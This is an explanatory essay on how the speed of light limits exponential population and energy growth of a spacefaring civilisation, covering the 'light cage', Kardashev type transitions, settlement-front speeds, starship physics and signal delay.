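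Von Hoerner estimated that the sphere holds 500,000 stars and 30,000 habitable planets, and that people would fill them all in 500 years. He seems to have miscalculated. A sphere with a radius of 50 parsecs has a volume of about 520,000 cubic parsecs, so at his density of 0.06 stars per cubic parsec it holds 31,000 stars. If 6% of those had a habitable planet, as he assumed, there would be 1,900 planets, and filling them would take about 380 years. The filling time depends on the logarithm of the number of planets, so an error of a factor of 16 changes it by only 140 years.

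Von Hoerner's 500 years start when a civilisation with a crowded planet begins mass emigration. Mullan and Haqq-Misra count from roughly the present and arrive at a date of about 2500. Von Hoerner also calculated that a Dyson sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun, with 560 million times Earth's surface area, would provide enough room for 1,000 years of 2% growth. By that measure, a Dyson sphere around one star would delay the problem for twice as long as settling 30,000 planets.

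Colin McInnes, a space engineer, named the limit the "light cage" in 2002. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) describes his calculation, in which growth of 1% a year gives a cage 300 light years in radius that a civilisation reaches after 8,000 years. The radius is again 3c/γ. The time is long because McInnes starts with a sphere the size of Earth and lets its volume grow by 1% a year. Expanding the radius from 6,370 kilometres to 300 light years takes (3/0.01) × ln(4.5 × 10^11), or 8,050 years. The sphere spends nearly 6,800 of those years expanding through almost empty space before it reaches the nearest star. A civilisation that expanded only when it needed more energy would reach the cage much sooner, because its energy use could double 44 times before it needed another star.

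Mullan and Haqq-Misra repeated von Hoerner's calculation with population growth of 0.87–1.23% a year. They found that people would reach the light-speed limit at a radius of 70–100 parsecs, between the years 2900 and 3400, after settling about 100,000 worlds. This assumes that Earth is already full and that there is one sufficiently Earthlike planet for every five stars. When they started instead from projections of population and growth for 2100, people reached the limit as early as about 2500, or never if the population had stopped growing. Most of the projections they consider reasonable put the limit about 10,000 years away, at a radius of 500–1,000 parsecs.

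Nachtrieb and Smith apply the argument to energy and call the result the "Asimov limit", citing a 1956 story by Isaac Asimov. Their coefficients put the limit about 4,360 years away at 1% growth. At 15%, the rate they consider for artificial intelligence, it is 237 years away, 33 years after type II, and the sphere has a radius of 20 light years and contains about 130 stars. They also describe a type III civilisation as a few centuries away at this rate, but this contradicts their formula, under which growth would have to slow when the civilisation had about a billionth of the Milky Way's stars.

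All four calculations give the same radius for the same growth rate, apart from rounding. Their times differ because they use different starting points. Here are the four methods at exactly 1% a year, where each gives a limit of 300 light years.

| Calculation | Starting point | Years to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mullan and Haqq-Misra | One full planet, 0.028 similar planets per cubic parsec | 1,140 |
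| Von Hoerner, with his published planet count | One full planet, 0.06 similar planets per cubic parsec | 1,220 |
| Nachtrieb and Smith | Present energy use, with stars as bright as the Sun | 4,360 |
| McInnes, as Wiley describes it | A sphere the size of Earth | 8,050 |

Nachtrieb and Smith's starting point suits a society that builds Dyson swarms. The planet-based figures are right only for a society that stays on planets and leaves nearly all of each star's light unused.

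*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) objects that the light cage describes settlement driven by population pressure, not exploration by machines that copy themselves. The objection is fair about distance, since the limit doesn't stop anyone from travelling beyond it. But if each probe needs a share of some star's material, the same geometry prevents the number of probes from continuing to double at a fixed rate once the front reaches its maximum speed.

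### Growth after the limit

Beyond the limit, the front moves at its top speed v, and exponential growth gives way to cubic growth at a rate of 3v/R a year. This rate equals γ at R = 3v/γ, so growth slows gradually from there. Doubling the volume requires a 26% larger radius, so the next doubling takes 0.26R/v years. For the population that had been doubling every 25 years, with a front moving at light speed, the next doubling takes 28 years and the one after that 35.

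The sphere then reaches the top and bottom of the Milky Way's disc of stars, which is roughly 1,000 light years thick near the Sun. The Sun lies close to the disc's middle plane, so once the radius is much more than 500 light years, the settled region is a flat cylinder whose volume grows only with the square of time. Its growth rate is 2v/R, and its volume doubles in 0.41R/v years.

| Radius (light years) | Years since the limit | Growth rate | Time to double again |
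|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 0 | 2.8% a year | 28 years |
| 200 | 92 | 1.5% a year | 52 years |
| 400 | 292 | 0.75% a year | 104 years |
| 1,000 | 892 | 0.2% a year | 410 years |
| 10,000 | 9,892 | 0.02% a year | 4,100 years |

The birth rate no longer appears in these formulas. A population that doubles every 70 years, or grows 1% a year, can keep doing so until the radius is 303 light years. One that doubles every 25 years has to slow down at 108 light years, and by 303 its growth has also fallen to 1% a year. From there on both expand identically. The higher birth rate only makes the second population reach the limit almost three thousand years earlier.

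The flat disc also changes the limit for populations growing by less than about 0.4% a year. Their exponential growth ends at a radius of roughly 2v/γ, because the disc is too thin to hold the full sphere. Mullan and Haqq-Misra's later estimate of 500–1,000 parsecs uses a sphere that would extend far above and below the disc, so it overstates the number of worlds inside.

Stars also move. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* that stars can be treated as fixed for up to about 100,000 years if ships travel at around 0.01c or more, much faster than the stars drift. Over longer times or with slower ships, settled stars drift away and mix with unsettled ones. The settled region then has no clear edge, and it can grow faster than the speed of the ships alone would suggest. This matters for a galaxy that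 takes millions of years to fill, but it makes no practical difference to where exponential growth ends, since the populations in the table reach that point within a few thousand years.

The slower growth that follows also ends eventually. *Percolation of 'Civilisation' in a Homogeneous Isotropic Universe* (2023) finds that the number of settled planets in a fixed spherical region follows a logistic curve, levelling off as the region fills. Cubic growth could resume on a larger scale if people moved on to other galaxies, which are scattered in all three dimensions. But in a universe dominated by dark energy, which makes space expand ever faster, planets beyond a certain distance recede faster than light, so settlers can never reach them.

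### Why type III cannot follow in 2,600 years

Kardashev's dates for types II and III, which assume growth of 1% a year, are 2,600 years apart. In that time, a front leaving the Sun at light speed would travel only 2,600 light years. The disc within that distance contains about 85 million stars, or 0.04% of the Milky Way's 200 billion. Exponential growth at 1% would have failed about halfway through that period, at a radius of 300 light years. For it to continue to a radius of 50,000 light years, the front would by then have to move at γR/2, where γ is the growth rate and R is the radius, or about 250 times the speed of light.

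Faster growth makes the contradiction worse. At 2.6% a year, Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculate that humanity would reach type III in 4030, only 890 years after type II, a date they call "not physically reasonable". They estimate that the gap must lengthen by at least three to four orders of magnitude, from roughly 1,000 years to between one and ten million. In Centauri Dreams, Robert Gray made the same objection to the simple extrapolation that puts type III 5,000 years from today.

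Distance alone sets a minimum time for settling the galaxy. The Sun is about 26,000 light years from the centre of a disc some 50,000 light years in radius, so light takes about 76,000 years to reach the far rim. At 0.1c the trip takes 760,000 years. Filling the last stars would add only a few thousand years.

Even slow ships would eventually settle the whole galaxy. Wright and colleagues assumed ships no faster than today's interplanetary probes, about 30 kilometres a second, and only one launch every 10,000 years from each settled system. They found that settlement would take at most 100 million to a billion years, partly because the stars' own motion carries settlers around. The longest estimate comes from a simulation by Erotokritos Skordilis, whose abstract appears in Davies (2026), in *The Journals*. The simulation models decisions about which giant structures to build, and in it a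 galaxy the size of the Milky Way takes about 1.3 billion years to convert to type III.

| Estimate | Years from type II to type III |
|---|---|
| Kardashev's 1% growth | 2,600 |
| Front at light speed | At least 76,000 |
| Front at 0.1c | At least 760,000 |
| Mullan and Haqq-Misra's correction | 1–10 million or more |
| Wright and colleagues, very slow ships | At most 100 million to 1 billion |
| Skordilis's simulation | 1.3 billion |

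Steady exponential growth could continue across the whole galaxy if it were slow enough. For the front to stay below light speed all the way to the far rim, the growth rate γ could be at most 2c/R, with R = 76,000 light years. That is 0.0026% a year, or one doubling every 26,000 years. Going from type II to type III would then take about 900,000 years. Nothing in the history of human population or energy use suggests that anyone could keep growth that low but still above zero.

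### Ways round the limit

Light speed limits the number of stars people can reach. Their population could keep growing for a while if they got more out of each star, either by supporting more people per watt or by releasing energy faster than stars do. Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, thinks advanced civilisations are more likely to stay compact and improve their use of what they have than to expand.

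| Change | Doublings added | Extra time at a 25-year doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Cut power per person from 2,400 watts to the body's own 100 | 4.6 | 115 years |
| Digital minds that use 20 watts each, as a brain does | 6.9 | 170 years |
| Settle every star inside the limit at light speed | 14 | 360 years |
| Digital minds near the thermodynamic minimum | 30 | 740 years |
| Fuse the Sun's matter on demand | 31 | 780 years |
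| Turn the Sun's whole mass into energy | 39 | 960 years |

**People per watt.** At 100 watts, a person would have only enough power to stay alive, with none for lamps, pumps or growing food, so 4.6 doublings is more than anyone could achieve with human bodies. Smaller bodies would help slightly. Among mammals, resting energy use rises roughly as body mass to the three-quarters power, so a person a tenth as heavy would need about a sixth as much energy, which adds 2.5 doublings.

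**Digital minds.** A human mind running on a computer would need no food or air, but nobody knows whether that is possible or how much computing it would take. The table uses an assumed rate of 10^15 elementary operations a second, each of which erases one bit of information. Erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a mind would need at least 3 millionths of a watt. That is 800 million times less than a person's present power use. Colder computers would need less energy per operation, but they would need enormous radiators.

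Computers that ran minds might also copy them quickly, which would bring the limit closer. A population that doubled every year would reach the limit at 4.3 light years, barely beyond Proxima, even if it expanded at light speed. Thirty extra doublings would last it 30 years. The machines in Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury scheme, which double their power every eight months, could not keep up that pace beyond 2.9 light years.

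**Burning matter faster.** Mullan and Haqq-Misra mention an exotic power source as an alternative to settling ten billion stars. The Sun holds far more energy than it is releasing. Fusing all its matter would yield about 0.7% of its mass as energy, enough for 100 billion years at its present output. With the formula for a stock of fuel from Nachtrieb and Smith, a society at type II whose demand grows by 2.8% a year would use it up in

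ln(0.0277 × 10^11 + 1) / 0.0277 = 780 years

The civilization would burn half of its fuel in the last 25 years, leaving it without fuel or the Sun. Turning the whole mass into energy would release about 140 times as much, but extend growth by only 180 years.

The need to get rid of waste heat would probably stop this growth much earlier. By the time the fusion fuel ran out, the society would be using 10^36 watts, a tenth of the output of the Milky Way. A sphere at a comfortable 300 K would need a radius of 1.5 light years to radiate that much.

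If people could convert matter fully into energy, live as minimal digital minds and use every star inside the limit, their population could double about 82 times after type II. At 25 years per doubling, that growth would last a little over 2,000 years. But waste heat would rule out this combination, because stars are too close together for each to have a large enough radiator.

There may be an even tighter limit. A paper by H. Lapczynski, also among the abstracts in Davies, combines the speed of light with gravity and the limit on how much information a region can hold. It finds that a civilisation could do the most computing over its lifetime at a radius well below the largest it could reach. This result depends on a simple model of how such a civilisation would build and power itself, so it is better evidence that size has drawbacks than of any particular best size.

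Each of these changes multiplies the possible population by a fixed factor, which a population that keeps doubling uses up in a limited time. Efficiency could replace new stars indefinitely only if it kept improving exponentially. With a 25-year doubling and a fixed supply of energy, power per person would have to halve every 25 years. After 1,000 years it would be 2 billionths of a watt, less than a thousandth of the minimum for the digital minds in the table.

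## How fast settlement can spread between stars

A settlement front moving at light speed is the best case for continued growth, but no real front could come close to that speed. The front moves more slowly than the ships, often several times more slowly, because settlers have to reach a star and build up a colony before they can send out ships of their own.

### Travel time and waiting time

If neighbouring stars are a distance d apart, ships travel at speed s and each colony waits w years before launching, the front moves a distance d every d/s + w years. Its speed is

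v = d / (d/s + w)

Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019) start from the same formula in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*. In *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review, the speed of a settlement front likewise depends on the spacecraft and the time settlers need to harness energy at each stop.

If stars are 10 light years apart and ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light, each trip lasts 100 years. A colony of 5,000 founders that doubles every 25 years grows to about 330 million people after 16 doublings, or 400 years, which is close to the present population of the United States. If that is enough people to build starships, the settlement front advances 10 light years every 500 years, an average of 0.02c, or a fifth of the ships' speed.

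The table shows the front speed for other ships and waiting times, with stars still 10 light years apart.

| Ship speed | Wait 100 years | Wait 400 years | Wait 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 0.009c | 0.007c | 0.005c |
| 0.1c | 0.05c | 0.02c | 0.009c |
| 0.5c | 0.08c | 0.024c | 0.01c |
| c | 0.09c | 0.024c | 0.01c |

If each colony waits 400 years before sending out its own ships, ships ten times as fast would speed up the settlement front by only about a fifth. Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, point out that even faster-than-light travel would make little difference if the wait is long enough. They compare interstellar settlement to Phoenician expansion. The Phoenicians founded Carthage, Carthaginians settled ports in Spain, and ships from those ports later reached America. Each colony took centuries or millennia to gather the resources for its own ventures.

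Settlers who want only certain kinds of star have to make longer trips. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) assumes that one star in a hundred has a nearby habitable planet, which puts suitable stars 31 light years apart. A ship at 0.15c takes 206 years to cover that distance. To keep the settlement front moving at 0.1c, each colony must launch its own ship 103 years after it is founded. If the front moves at 0.01c, each colony has 2,900 years to prepare, and at 0.001c it has 31,000.

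Real fronts would be somewhat slower than the formula suggests, because the next suitable star rarely lies straight ahead. Surveys could add another delay. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* argues that probes would have to inspect a destination before anyone risked sending people. At 0.1c, a probe would take 100 years to reach a star 10 light years away, and its report would take another 10 to come back. A colony could avoid most of this delay by sending the probe while its own population was still growing.

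At 0.02c and a 25-year doubling time, exponential growth has to end at R = 3v/γ, or 2.2 light years from the Sun, about half the distance to Proxima. Slower growth barely extends this distance because each colony then takes longer to grow large enough to launch. If every colony waits for 16 doublings, the limit is at most 2.7 light years from the Sun, whatever the growth rate.

### The part-filled shell behind the front

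A colony that can launch ships is still almost empty by the standard of a Dyson swarm. Growing from 5,000 founders to the 1.6 × 10^23 people that a star like the Sun can support takes

log2(1.6 × 10^23 / 5,000) = 64.8 doublings

or 1,620 years at 25 years per doubling. During that time a front at 0.02c moves on by 32 light years. Behind the frontier there is therefore a shell 32 light years thick in which people have reached the stars but not filled them.

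| Doubling time | Wait before launching | Front speed | Time to fill a star | Thickness of the shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 400 years | 0.020c | 1,620 years | 32 light years |
| 35 years | 560 years | 0.015c | 2,270 years | 34 light years |
| 70 years | 1,120 years | 0.008c | 4,540 years | 37 light years |

The thickness of the shell of partly filled stars behind the frontier hardly depends on the growth rate, because slower growth delays the next launch about as much as it delays the filling. At first, the shell takes up much of the settled region. When the frontier is 100 light years from the Sun, only the stars within 68 light years are full, and they make up 31% of all settled stars.

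Most of the shell is nearly empty. If the population doubles every 25 years, a star holds less than 1% of its eventual population for the first 1,450 years, then fills in the last 170. The front moves just over 3 light years in those 170 years. So the frontier of exploration is 32 light years ahead of a much sharper edge, and nearly everyone lives inside that edge.

Some stars inside the frontier will also have no settlers for a while, because ships miss them on the first pass. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues calculate that this patchy zone would be between 5 and 117 light years wide across the range of conditions they simulated.

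### Why mass emigration cannot sustain growth

Moving a full star's surplus people elsewhere would take more energy than the star emits even at 0.01c, and the cost per kilogram is a hundred times higher at 0.1c. The kinetic energy of a bare 100-kilogram person at 0.1c is

½ × 100 × (3 × 10^7)² = 4.5 × 10^16 joules

which is that person's share of power, at 2,400 watts, for almost 600,000 years.

Sending away the 4.4 × 10^21 people that a full solar system gains each year at a 25-year doubling would take

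4.4 × 10^21 × 4.5 × 10^16 = 2.0 × 10^38 joules a year

The Sun emits 1.26 × 10^34 joules a year, so the emigrants would need about 16,000 times its output. This ratio doesn't depend on the size of the population as long as everyone lives on 2,400 watts, because the number of emigrants and the energy supply are both proportional to the population.

Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so slower travel takes less energy. If emigration used the Sun's whole output, leaving no power for anyone who stayed behind, the emigrants' bodies could leave at 0.0008c, or 240 kilometres a second, and would take about 5,300 years to reach Proxima.

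A real starship would be far heavier than its passengers. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite Stephen Ashworth's design for a ship that would carry 10,000 people at 0.05c. Its mass is 10 million tonnes, or 1,000 tonnes per passenger, the same as NASA's wheel-shaped habitat. It needs 6.9 × 10^24 joules, which is six years' energy for the society of 900 billion people that Ashworth imagined would build it. Sending away a full solar system's annual population increase in such ships would take 240 million times the Sun's output.

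However, a type II society would have ample energy to found colonies. With 1% of the Sun's output, it could launch 18 million of Ashworth's ships a year, enough to send one to every star in the Milky Way within about 11,000 years. Each year's ships would carry only one in 24 billion of the people added to the population that year. Sending machines would take even less energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) considers a 10-kilogram probe that could start an automated industry at another star. At 0.1c, its kinetic energy would be 4.5 × 10^15 joules, less than a type I society uses in half a second.

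Von Hoerner likewise argued that emigration would not relieve crowding at home, so anyone who pays for a starship needs some other reason.

### How fast the ships could go

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, calculated that nuclear fusion could propel a ship to 0.1c. Fusing hydrogen releases 0.7% of its mass as energy, and the kinetic energy of a ship at 0.1c is 0.5% of its mass. Hart assumed that the engine turns a third of the fusion energy into motion. Speeding up then takes 2.14 tonnes of fuel for every tonne of ship, and since the ship must also carry fuel for braking, it leaves with about nine times its own weight in fuel.

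Higher speeds are much harder. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, works out the limits for a civilisation with technology as good as physics allows, including engines that convert matter completely into energy. If such a civilisation makes a fraction f of its material into probes and burns the rest to launch them, the probes leave at

s = c × √(1 − f²)

Reaching 0.1c uses up only 0.5% of the material. Reaching 0.87c uses half of it.

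Braking is a more serious limit, because a probe has to carry what it needs to stop even if a laser or some other machine at home launched it. With a rocket whose exhaust leaves at speed u, each kilogram that stops at the destination needs a mass at the start of braking of

e^[(c/u) × artanh(s/c)]

kilograms, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. Sandberg gives exhaust speeds of 0.04c for fission and 0.119c for fusion, while a perfect matter-to-light engine has an exhaust speed of c.

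| Cruising speed | Fission | Fusion | Matter to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 12 kg | 2.3 kg | 1.1 kg |
| 0.5c | 920,000 kg | 101 kg | 1.7 kg |
| 0.8c | 850 billion kg | 10,200 kg | 3.0 kg |

A fusion rocket that also had to launch itself to 0.1c would need 5.4 kilograms, about the square of 2.3, which is better than Hart's cautious estimate. At half the speed of light, fusion is barely practical even for braking alone. A probe could save some of the braking fuel by using a magnetic sail, which slows it down against the thin gas between stars.

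Dust is the other danger. Sandberg compares the energy of an impact with the energy needed to break every chemical bond in the probe, about 66 million joules per kilogram for diamond. A grain of 2.5 micrograms, which he considers a plausible hazard, hits with 1.1 million joules at 0.1c, about the energy of a quarter of a kilogram of TNT. By this test, such a grain would destroy a 30-gram probe travelling faster than about 0.13c. Heavier probes can go faster, and braking usually limits their speed more than dust does.

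Nobody knows how common such grains are. Most interstellar dust grains are millions of times lighter, but recent observations suggest that large ones are more common than astronomers expected. Drake (1985) discussed the fear that larger particles would destroy any ship travelling at a few per cent of light speed, and noted that meteor studies did not support this fear, at least for the inner solar system.

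A civilisation can also send spare probes. If a probe meets on average n grains that would destroy it, one in e^n probes gets through. The civilisation would have to send about 7 probes for each arrival if n is 2, and about 22,000 if n is 10. The number of probes needed rises exponentially with distance, which favours short trips with stops. Interstellar gas also heats the front of a fast probe, but only by about 14 watts per square metre at 0.1c, compared with 46,000 at 0.87c.

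Sandberg adds that waiting for a faster ship can mean arriving sooner. For a star 10 light years away, a ship at 0.05c takes 200 years and one at 0.1c takes 100. If engineers double the ship's speed in less than a century, the later ship can arrive first. A colony that expects faster ships might therefore wait longer than its population growth requires.

### Why estimates for the galaxy differ so much

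Hart asked whether settlers from elsewhere would have had time to reach Earth. He supposed that humanity sends expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light years, and that their colonies send out expeditions in turn. If the ships travel at 0.1c and the colonies don't pause between voyages, settlement would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. Pauses as long as the voyages would double that to 1.3 million years. With a 400-year pause after each 100-year voyage, it would take 3.3 million years.

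Eric M. Jones of Los Alamos, who is not the Jones cited in earlier sections, simulated the spread of settlement with randomly chosen destinations and population growth driving each new wave of ships. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues report that his settlement front moved at 6% of the ships' speed, while Newman and Sagan give his result as about 10%. If the ships travel at 0.1c, the front would take 10–17 million years to cross 100,000 light years. Jones concluded in *Estimates of expansion time scales* that the expansion would slow or stop only under extreme assumptions about population growth, emigration or the range of ships.

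Newman and Sagan treated settlement as diffusion, the way ink spreads through water. Each move is random, so settlers often go sideways or back, and their distance from home grows only with the square root of the number of moves. In an extreme example from *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026), a single ship wandering at 0.1c between stars a light year apart would need 10 billion trips, or 100 billion years, to get 100,000 light years from home. A large fleet could cover that distance in about a million years.

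The diffusion coefficient D measures how quickly such moves spread a population out. If a fraction ε of the people at each star emigrates every year, and the next habitable system is a distance Δx away, then in three dimensions

D = ε × Δx² / 6

Newman and Sagan combined this with logistic growth at each star, and assumed that people are more likely to emigrate from crowded places. Their equations produce a front that moves at the steady speed

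v = k × √(Dγ)

where k is between 0.45 and 2, depending on how strongly crowding drives emigration. Higher growth supplies more people and a higher D moves them farther, and both raise the speed.

They set the emigration rate ε at 10^−8 a year, equivalent to one ship of 10,000 people leaving a planet of 10 billion every century. They set the distance Δx at 3.2 parsecs, about 10 light years, and the growth rate γ at 0.01% a year, which doubles the population every 6,900 years. With these values, the front moves about 10^−6 parsecs a year, or 1 kilometre a second, which is slower than the Voyager spacecraft.

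From this speed they calculated how long the nearest independently arisen civilisation must have lasted for its settlement front to have reached Earth. The minimum is 3 × 10^7 years if populations grow until each star is full. It is 1.3 × 10^10 years under strict zero growth, in which the total population never rises, so settlers only spread the same people over more stars and the front keeps slowing down. Neither figure is the time needed to fill the galaxy. In the first case the front only has to cover the distance to Earth, which is about 40 parsecs according to the formulas, though Newman and Sagan's text gives 64. Crossing 100,000 light years at the same speed would take 26 billion years.

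Newman and Sagan traced their disagreement with Eric Jones to where the settlers come from. In their model, neighbouring full stars exchange equal numbers of people, so only the edge supplies settlers for new stars. They argued that interior worlds would need all their own resources, and that Jones's model let every full world contribute, which would make the front accelerate. The source of the settlers seems to be a side issue, because ships with a limited range cannot carry people from the interior to the frontier in one trip. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also report that a later version of Newman and Sagan's calculation reproduced Jones's results. Newman and Sagan's fronts were slow because they assumed low rates.

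The smooth formula also breaks down at Newman and Sagan's own values. It treats the stars as continuous territory, which works only if the front is much thicker than the gaps between them. The relevant thickness, √(D/γ), comes to 0.013 parsecs, while the stars are 3.2 parsecs apart. Counting star by star is more realistic. If a full star sends ε/6 of its capacity to each of six neighbours every year, the arrivals and their descendants fill a neighbour after roughly

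t = (1/γ) × ln(1 + 6γ/ε)

years. At Newman and Sagan's values that is 110,000 years, whereas their formula implies 2.6 million years for the same step.

The table compares the two methods for a galaxy 100,000 light years across, with ships travelling at 0.1c. It includes growth at the American frontier rate and emigration of 3 people in 10,000 a year, Newman and Sagan's estimate for European migration to North America in the eighteenth century.

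| Growth rate | Emigrants each year | Crossing time, smooth formula | Crossing time, star by star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 million | 26 billion years | 1.1 billion years |
| 2.8% | 1 in 100 million | 1.5 billion years | 7 million years |
| 0.01% | 3 in 10,000 | 150 million years | 110 million years |
| 2.8% | 3 in 10,000 | 9 million years | 3 million years |

Emigration and growth matter equally in the smooth formula, but growth matters much more when settlement is modeled star by star, because a few founders who multiply quickly soon outnumber later arrivals. Raising the growth rate from 0.01% to 2.8% cuts the settlement time from over a billion years to 7 million, even if emigration stays at one ship a century.

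The disagreement is therefore about how fast people multiply on an empty world. Newman and Sagan expected starfaring societies to grow very slowly, and thought that generations on a ship with fixed supplies would reinforce the habit of slow growth. But they applied the same growth rate to full and empty worlds, whereas colonial America's population grew more than twice as fast as Europe's. A colony needs only a few centuries of fast growth before it can launch its own ships, and may stop growing later.

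The front also consists of the descendants of whichever colonies did launch. In Nautilus' *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox*, the astronomer Jason Wright objects to theories in which every member of every species avoids colonising forever, an assumption he calls the "monocultural fallacy". His objection seems right for a front of thousands of separate societies, but it has less force for the first few steps, when one cautious culture could make all the decisions.

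### Moving stars and settlements that die

All of these calculations treat the stars as fixed. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues let the stars move at an average of 30 kilometres a second relative to one another. They also allowed for most stars being unsuitable, which they call the "Aurora effect", after a Kim Stanley Robinson novel in which settlers reach a habitable planet and find they cannot live there.

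If the stars stood still, a short ship range could stop the front. In the model, the front keeps moving only if a cube with sides equal to that range contains at least 0.88 suitable stars on average. Near the Sun there are about 0.0023 stars per cubic light year, so the range must be at least 7 light years if every star is suitable, 16 if one in ten is, and 34 if one in a hundred is.

Because stars move, settlement can continue even when a colony has no suitable star in range. The colony can wait until one drifts close enough, and meanwhile its own star carries it into new territory. The fastest stars move at about 100 kilometres a second, and at that speed settlement crosses 100,000 light years in 300 million years. In the model, the crossing never takes longer than this, however slow the ships or rare the suitable stars. The model leaves out the galaxy's uneven rotation and any improvement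 in technology, both of which would make settlement faster.

The suitable stars behind the front also have time to fill. Going from one settled system to 100 billion takes about 36 doublings, so a galaxy 10 billion years old would be full unless each settlement took more than 270 million years to found another. (Full here means that every suitable system has a settlement, not a complete Dyson swarm.)

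A 2021 simulation by a team that included two of the same astronomers made more pessimistic assumptions about the ships. Roughly Daily reports that they travelled at 10 kilometres a second, had a range of 10 light years and left each settlement only once every 10,000 years. No civilisation lasted more than 100 million years, but settlers still occupied the whole inner galaxy in a billion years. Centauri Dreams describes the front of settlement speeding up towards the crowded centre and stalling in the sparse outer regions, so a single average speed does not describe the whole galaxy well. *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* (2022) finds that the pace depends on how long a civilisation waits before it migrates, and considers people who stay put until another star passes close by.

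*Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) estimates a similar time for settlers who make almost no effort. Each civilisation founds one settlement every 100,000 years, by which time a suitable star is likely to have come within 3.2 light years. If a starship takes 10,000 rocket launches to assemble, that averages one launch per decade. The settlers want only a few neighbours close enough to talk to, but the stars' motion spreads their settlements through nearly the whole galaxy in a billion years.

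Pauses between trips slow a settlement front much less between galaxies than between stars. A ship at 0.1c takes 10 million years to cross a gap of a million light years, so a 100,000-year pause at the end slows the front by only 1%. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) takes 0.1c as its slow case for waves of probes that spread across the universe. Inside the Milky Way, a front at that speed would need ships faster than 0.1c or no stops.

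Settlements may also die out. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues find that the settled share X of suitable systems then approaches a balance between new foundations and deaths:

X = 1 − L/S

Here L is the average time a settlement takes to launch a successful colony, S is how long settlements last, and X is the fraction of suitable systems that are occupied. If a settlement founds a colony every 500,000 years and lasts a million years, half of the suitable systems are occupied at any time. If L is longer than S, settlements die out faster than they found new ones, and X should fall to zero.

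In one simulation, groups of tens of settled systems survived even though settlements lasted 125,000 years and took about 210,000 to launch a colony. Suitable stars happened to lie close together in these groups, so a neighbour soon replaced any settlement that died. Large empty regions separated the groups. A settlement front can therefore cross the whole galaxy and still leave big gaps behind it, which is one possible reason why no settlers are visible from Earth.

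The model counts a settlement as dead once it can no longer launch ships or has permanently lost interest in doing so, though its people may still be there. A star whose inhabitants never send out another ship would count as empty in the model even if its population later grew to 10^23.

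## What signal delay does to a civilisation spread over light years

Settlers can send radio or laser messages to other stars without launching another ship. These travel at the speed of light, far faster than any likely settlement front, but a reply from even the nearest star takes more than eight years. The light times below for the solar system, Proxima and the Andromeda galaxy come from NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?* The last column shows how much a population that doubles every 25 years would grow while it waited.

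| Destination | One way | Message and reply | Growth while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth to Mars | 3–22 minutes | 6–44 minutes | 0.0002% at most |
| Earth to Neptune | 4 hours 10 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes | 0.003% |
| Proxima Centauri | 4.24 years | 8.5 years | 27% |
| 108 light years away | 108 years | 216 years | 400-fold |
| Far rim of the Milky Way | 76,000 years | 152,000 years | No longer exponential |
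| Andromeda | 2.5 million years | 5 million years | No longer exponential |

Exponential growth with a 25-year doubling time reaches its limit at 108 light years, even if the frontier of settlement moves at light speed. Sending a message that far and receiving a reply takes 216 years, or 8.64 doubling times, in which a population that kept doubling at that rate would grow about 400-fold.

Behind a front moving at light speed, exponential growth ends at a radius of 3c/γ, where γ is the annual growth rate. Sending a message that far and getting a reply takes 6/γ years, during which the population multiplies by e^6, or 403, whatever the growth rate. If the front moves at a fraction β of light speed, the factor is e^(6β), which is only 1.8 at 0.1c. At that speed, replies still arrive within one doubling time when exponential growth ends, and delay causes most of its harm later, during the long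 period of cubic growth.

Signal delay hardly matters before a civilisation reaches type II. Across a Dyson swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, a message and its reply would take at most about 33 minutes. Residents on opposite sides couldn't hold a live conversation, but they could hold an election or change a law within a day. European governments once ran colonies by letters that took months. Travel is a bigger problem, since Voyager 2 needed 12 years to reach Neptune. A government on Earth would need police and rescue crews stationed throughout the solar system, but it could send them new orders the same day.

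Fast digital minds would be an exception. To a mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain, a 33-minute wait would feel like three weeks. If such minds also doubled their numbers every eight months, they would multiply nearly 7,000-fold while waiting for an answer from Proxima.

### What a distant government could not do

If people in the solar system proposed a law to everyone within 108 light years, the last votes would arrive 216 years later, 108 years after they were cast. If the population doubled every 25 years, it would have grown 20-fold in those 108 years, so nearly everyone living under the law would have been born too late to vote on it.

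Limits on births would be even harder to enforce. A young colony 10 light years away might promise to keep its population steady and then start doubling every 25 years. The news would take 10 years to reach the Sun, and a ship at 0.1c would take another 100 to reach the colony, which by then would have 21 times as many people. The same delay would defeat a limit on mining or on claims to new stars.

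Rescue is hopeless over these distances, because a call for help from Proxima and the voyage of a ship sent in reply at 0.1c would take a total of 47 years. Trade in goods would also suffer. If investments at home double every 25 years, a buyer who pays in advance for a cargo from Proxima could have invested the money instead and had 3.6 times the price by the time the cargo arrived. For designs or music sent by radio, the lost returns would be only 27% of the price, so people at neighbouring stars might well sell each other information.

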